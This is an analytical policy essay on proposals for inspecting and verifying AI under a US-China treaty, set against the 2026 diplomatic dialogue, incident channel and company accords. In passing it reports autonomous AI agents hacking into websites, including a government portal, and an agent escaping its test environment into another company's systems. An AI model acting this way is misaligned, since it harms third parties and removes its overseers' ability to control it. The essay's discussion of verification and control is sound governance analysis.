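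The three proponents accept that such a balance would have to be maintained. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into what the data centres are doing. These are sensible measures, but transparency requires states to let someone monitor the data centres, which is the problem deterrence was supposed to avoid.

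History gives reason to doubt that states would carry out the threat. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided not to, even though China was far weaker then than it is now.

MIRI's draft and Plan A both contain a version of the same threat, but they would define the offence beforehand and give each side a way to check before acting. This would make a mistaken attack less likely.

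### Who would control the inspectors

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that takes all its decisions by consensus. Challenge inspections would need the Council's approval, so either country could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Inspectors would already be in the declared data centres, so the veto would protect undeclared ones, a gap the INF Treaty also had.

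The Council would also judge whether a Protective Action had been justified. If that judgment also required consensus, a country that had bombed a data centre could block a finding against itself.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would also hold permanent seats here, and ten elected members. A majority could approve an inspection anywhere, and no member would have a veto.

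A great power with a veto can keep inspectors out when it has most to hide, but without one it may refuse to join, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 when it expected to lose every vote. A compromise would give each of the two powers a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse. The INF Treaty worked this way at declared sites, but for AI the right would have to extend to undeclared ones. MIRI's draft already allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so the change would be to let the accuser use them without asking permission.

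Other countries have a different complaint. Under MIRI's draft, a university in Brazil that wanted to do a training run of 10²³ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The American and Chinese governments would receive everything the technical staff learned in every member country. The Netherlands could not sell a chip-making machine to South Korea unless both governments agreed. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendments it adopted would bind everyone. Countries that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips and could still face Protective Actions.

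Taiwan would be in an especially strange position because China, which claims the island, would have a veto over the rules for Taiwan's chip factories. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would give inspectors a legal way in, but it would leave open the political question of who sends them.

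Plan A is vaguer about the role of other countries and a little more generous to them. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo says the larger AI powers and chip-making countries would take part from early on, but admits the plan is unclear about how much power each would have. A country that hosted American or Chinese data centres would have leverage because it could seize them.

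MIRI defends its proposal by arguing that a small council can act quickly and that its membership reflects where the power lies. This argument has some merit. The two countries would also be bound by the same limits as everyone else, which the nuclear powers were not under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But fairness affects whether the regime works as well as whether it is just. Both plans depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to track chips, and governments that have no say in the rules have less reason to enforce them against their own companies.

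The companion draft shows that some of this could change with few drawbacks. Its proposed agency would keep the details of a declared training run confidential unless it found a violation, and a conference with one vote per country would set overall policy and the budget. The United States and China could accept the confidentiality rule without losing any control over inspections of each other.

### How far each design goes beyond the record

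The table ranks the designs by how far they go beyond anything great powers have accepted, starting with the most familiar.

| | Design | Closest thing great powers have accepted | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open global investment | Foreign shareholders in important companies | A rival's investors owning part of a company that might decide the rivalry |
| 2 | Intelsat model | Intelsat itself, among partners | Sharing control of the most advanced AI |
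| 3 | Alva Myrdal inspectorate | OPCW inspections of chemical plants | Automatic inspections, in an industry central to the rivalry |
| 4 | Deterrence | Living under the threat of nuclear retaliation | Putting up with actual sabotage without escalating |
| 5 | Plan A | START inspections | Publishing the research and giving a rival the off switch |
| 6 | MIRI's halt | START limits, and the destruction of chemical weapons | Giving up a vital technology, and disarming before leaving the treaty |

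Deterrence is hard to rank because it requires nobody's consent. It ranks fourth because it would be stable only if a great power did not retaliate in kind after an attack destroyed one of its data centres.

MIRI's halt comes last, after Plan A, because both countries would give up something they still wanted, under a treaty they could not leave without losing their chips. Plan A would reveal more than the halt, since the whole world could read the research. However, Plan A ends around 2040 with governments handing control of things like nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust. If that counts as part of the design, Plan A should come last instead.

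An agreement that only required notice of large training runs, like Daley's or the second stage of MIRI's path, would rank about third. The United States and Russia notified each other of missile launches for decades without having to stop building anything.

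## Whether new institutions for AI are emerging fast enough

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It would be used only after something had gone wrong, whereas Daley's agreement would give each side notice of a large training run before it began. Even so, the channel and the dialogue announced with it are the only standing arrangements on AI between the two governments.

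### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials had run the talks without the agencies that understood advanced models.

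Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda, and Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks.

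The US-China AI dialogue took about four months to begin. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up during trade talks between 20 and 23 September and held a first session there, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi was in Washington for a state visit the same week. Before the two presidents met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Xi then told his hosts that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

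The two official accounts of the outcome nearly match. The seventh of the eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same elements but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House reported that Xi had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The word hardly matters, but the episode shows how two governments can describe the same conversation differently when they have not signed a common text.

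Neither government announced inspections, an exchange of technical records, or any way to check what the other side reports. They also did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to trigger the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

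The channel would be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, wondered how Washington could convince Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A phone call would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over the agent's logs, which could reveal how the company builds its agents, so even an incident channel could face the transparency-security trade-off.

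Shortly before the presidents met again in November, The Straits Times still described the channel as an idea they would try to advance.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua did not mention military decisions or any session of the AI dialogue.

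The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The public evidence for the understanding therefore comes mostly from one American official.

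Bessent also described two different rules. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and later says "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second rule would let a general order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose the targets, which the first would seem to forbid. "Involved" is vague too, since it could mean anything from planning an operation to clicking a button. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

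Compliance with the understanding would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human to approve each target can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to see the software and the rules for using it, which armed forces guard closely.

In May, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested building on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue*, he proposed bringing in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. If Bessent's account is right, the presidents have now extended the principle to all major military operations, but they haven't added the detail that would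 let anyone check compliance.

### Agreements with companies and international bodies

Governments have also started several other initiatives, though none of them gives the United States or China a right to inspect the other.

In September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They wrote that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author negotiated security agreements for the American committee that reviews foreign investment, points out that a company cannot break a promise made with "believe" and "should". The signatories use "will" only at the end, where they commit to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord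 "morally binding", but it would fail the legal test for the investment committee's agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

The American government already tests some models. Its nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have been testing since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons, Asia Society reports. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release, to test them for dangerous hacking abilities. This access is voluntary, and China learns nothing from the tests. But the work could train the people a treaty would need to examine models.

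China's main initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. When Xi promoted the idea in November 2025, he said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). China has since launched it in Shanghai. Some people in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, so WAICO is unlikely to bind American companies.

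Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that its foreign ministry repeated this position. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises existing research without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could give governments a shared account of the risks, but it cannot compel laboratories to provide information.

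In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks are most relevant to inspection, but their value would depend on who appointed the checkers and whether a company or government could turn them away.

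### Limits proposed by the companies

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

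Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

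Inspectors could measure a model's perplexity by giving it text it had never seen and recording its predictions, without looking at its code or training data. This would expose much less than re-running part of a training run. But they would need to know that they had been given the company's strongest model, because the company could hide a better one, much as a government could leave a data centre off its list.

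The exchange is useful because two leading rivals are discussing numbers in public. But neither company can bind the other, and a limit that only American companies observed would slow them but not their Chinese competitors.

The table places these initiatives on the scale of intrusiveness described at the start, which runs from remote observation (1) to foreign ownership (6).

| Initiative | What outsiders could learn | Place on the scale | Can it bind anyone? |
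|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | What the other government chooses to report | 2, in a weak form | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | Nothing | None | No |
| White House accord | Nothing, unless companies publish their audits | None | No |
| WAICO | No monitoring announced | None | Its members at most |
| UN panel and dialogue | Summaries of existing research | None | No |
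| Manchester Compact | Risks, incidents and the results of independent checks | 2, or 3 if checkers can enter companies | Not yet |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | A model's score on an agreed test | 2, or 3 if outsiders run the test | Only companies that agree |

### The argument from speed

After a weapon's first large-scale use in war, governments took at least 10 years to reach a new agreement or create an agency, and at least 43 years to let inspectors into a great power. The argument from speed is that governments will have far less time with AI.

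The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous best. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, about as long as Washington and Beijing took to hold the first session of their dialogue.

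Scores on a single test can change faster. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its mathematics test FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. That same month, Xiao complained that the United States and China had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

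Suppose negotiators wanted to stop AI at its present level, a score of 174, and needed two years to agree. If the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, it would reach about 202 before the treaty took effect. Governments would then have to persuade companies to withdraw models 28 points above the limit that many people relied on. They could instead set a higher limit in advance, but they would have to guess what models with that score could do.

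Delay does less damage to an agreement that only requires countries to give notice. A rule that each country must announce its largest training runs would still make sense in two years, though the size threshold might need to change.

The index measures performance on tests, however, and nobody knows which score would be dangerous. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. This suggests governments may have more time than the index implies before AI can replace skilled researchers. They have less time to prepare for dangers that require less ability, since OpenAI's agents were already breaking into websites.

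Governments have been quick by one historical measure. The UN created its scientific panel less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison isn't exact, because the historical delays start from a weapon's use in war and ChatGPT is not a weapon. But it suggests that monitoring will be the slow part, since governments have set up dialogues and panels fairly quickly.

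### What a shock could do

Disasters and near-disasters can speed up diplomacy. The United States proposed international ownership of the nuclear industry less than a year after Hiroshima. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a partial nuclear test ban within weeks. An AI accident that frightened both governments might have a similar effect.

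In the same history, shocks alone did not bring about inspections. The 1946 plan failed, and after the missile crisis Khrushchev refused any inspections. American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988. Fear made governments talk in both cases, but they admitted inspectors only later, when they also thought inspections were safe and the rival might keep its word.

Asia Society doubts that AI will have an equivalent of the first atomic explosion, because private companies develop it through many software updates and people use it in many different ways. A series of smaller incidents could persuade governments more gradually. During one test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao says an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. This is encouraging, although the help came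 from freely available software, not from the Chinese government.

A shock could also make agreement harder. Xiao warns that a government with little time and little trust might mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate. The accident would then strengthen the people who wanted to race ahead. The best argument for making the incident channel work soon is that the two governments could use it on the day of such an accident, when it would be too late to settle who should answer calls.

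### Whether AI could help

AI could also speed up the work. Negotiators could use it to compare drafts, look for loopholes and predict how the other side might cheat. Engineers could use it to develop the sealed monitoring devices that Harack and colleagues thought might need five years of serious effort. Each government could use its own AI to check a device for hidden flaws before trusting it.

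This would help with the technical delays, but politics caused most of the delay before the INF Treaty, and faster drafting would not have changed Khrushchev's mind.

A more ordinary obstacle, Asia Society finds, is that the people who understand advanced models in the United States and China are mostly not the people with authority. The main American testing centre, CAISI, cannot block the release of a model, and all its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days over his earlier work for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China has several agencies with an interest in AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the most advanced models.

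Asia Society expects the talks to produce several small arrangements over at least one to two years, such as contacts between technical experts and measures against cyberattacks and biological misuse. AI could help those experts test models, but only a government can decide which of its agencies can act on the results.

Bessent and He lead the dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations they lead. Neither country has put its arms control officials in charge. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva probably lacked. However, the Treasury does not usually lead on AI, and Asia Society thinks Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

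### Rivalry and the hope of a lead

The two governments may also have decided they don't want much more than this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced AI chips remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xiao had advised in September against imposing new restrictions just before a round of talks. The meeting still went ahead, so rivalry has not stopped the two sides from talking. But exchanging lists of chips, a basic part of most proposed agreements, would be harder while one side is trying to keep the other from getting any.

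The Americans also think they are winning. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said China was probably many years behind in chips. The gap in models looks smaller. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimated in October that models anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability.

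A short lead should make an agreement more attractive, because neither side can count on staying ahead for long. It will not have that effect if American leaders expect, rightly or wrongly, that AI will start improving itself and turn a six-month lead into a permanent one. Bessent's remarks suggest that they still hope to stay ahead.

The companies also have a commercial incentive to build more capable models, which the White House accord did not change. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump thought both he and Xi wanted regulation. He may have meant national rules, but it is hard to tell what he would accept.

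Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States designed alone. The Soviet Union objected similarly to the Baruch Plan, which it expected Washington to control. Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the talks, which Xiao sees as a mistake because it lets the Americans set most of the topics.

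Some American politicians want to go much further than their president. Before the September summit, lawmakers and industry leaders urged Trump to pursue a safety framework with Xi. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Congress could make testing compulsory for American companies without waiting for China, which would give the United States some of the institutions it would need to carry out a treaty.

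Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought Trump had approved the talks more easily because he was confident in the American lead. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is more open, and its full title also advises against counting them out.

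Chan is probably right about a treaty with inspectors in the next year or two. No official on either side has publicly proposed one, and neither government has an agency ready to carry it out. The Atlantic Council's caution still seems sensible over a longer period, because both governments have moved quickly. In early May they had not formally discussed AI for two years, and by late September they had a dialogue and had agreed on a channel. Gorbachev's government went from refusing inspections to accepting them in about two years, which few people had expected.

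Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. They could make some progress there without inspectors by publishing a joint text of the Shenzhen understanding that defines a major military operation and by naming the officials who will answer the incident channel.
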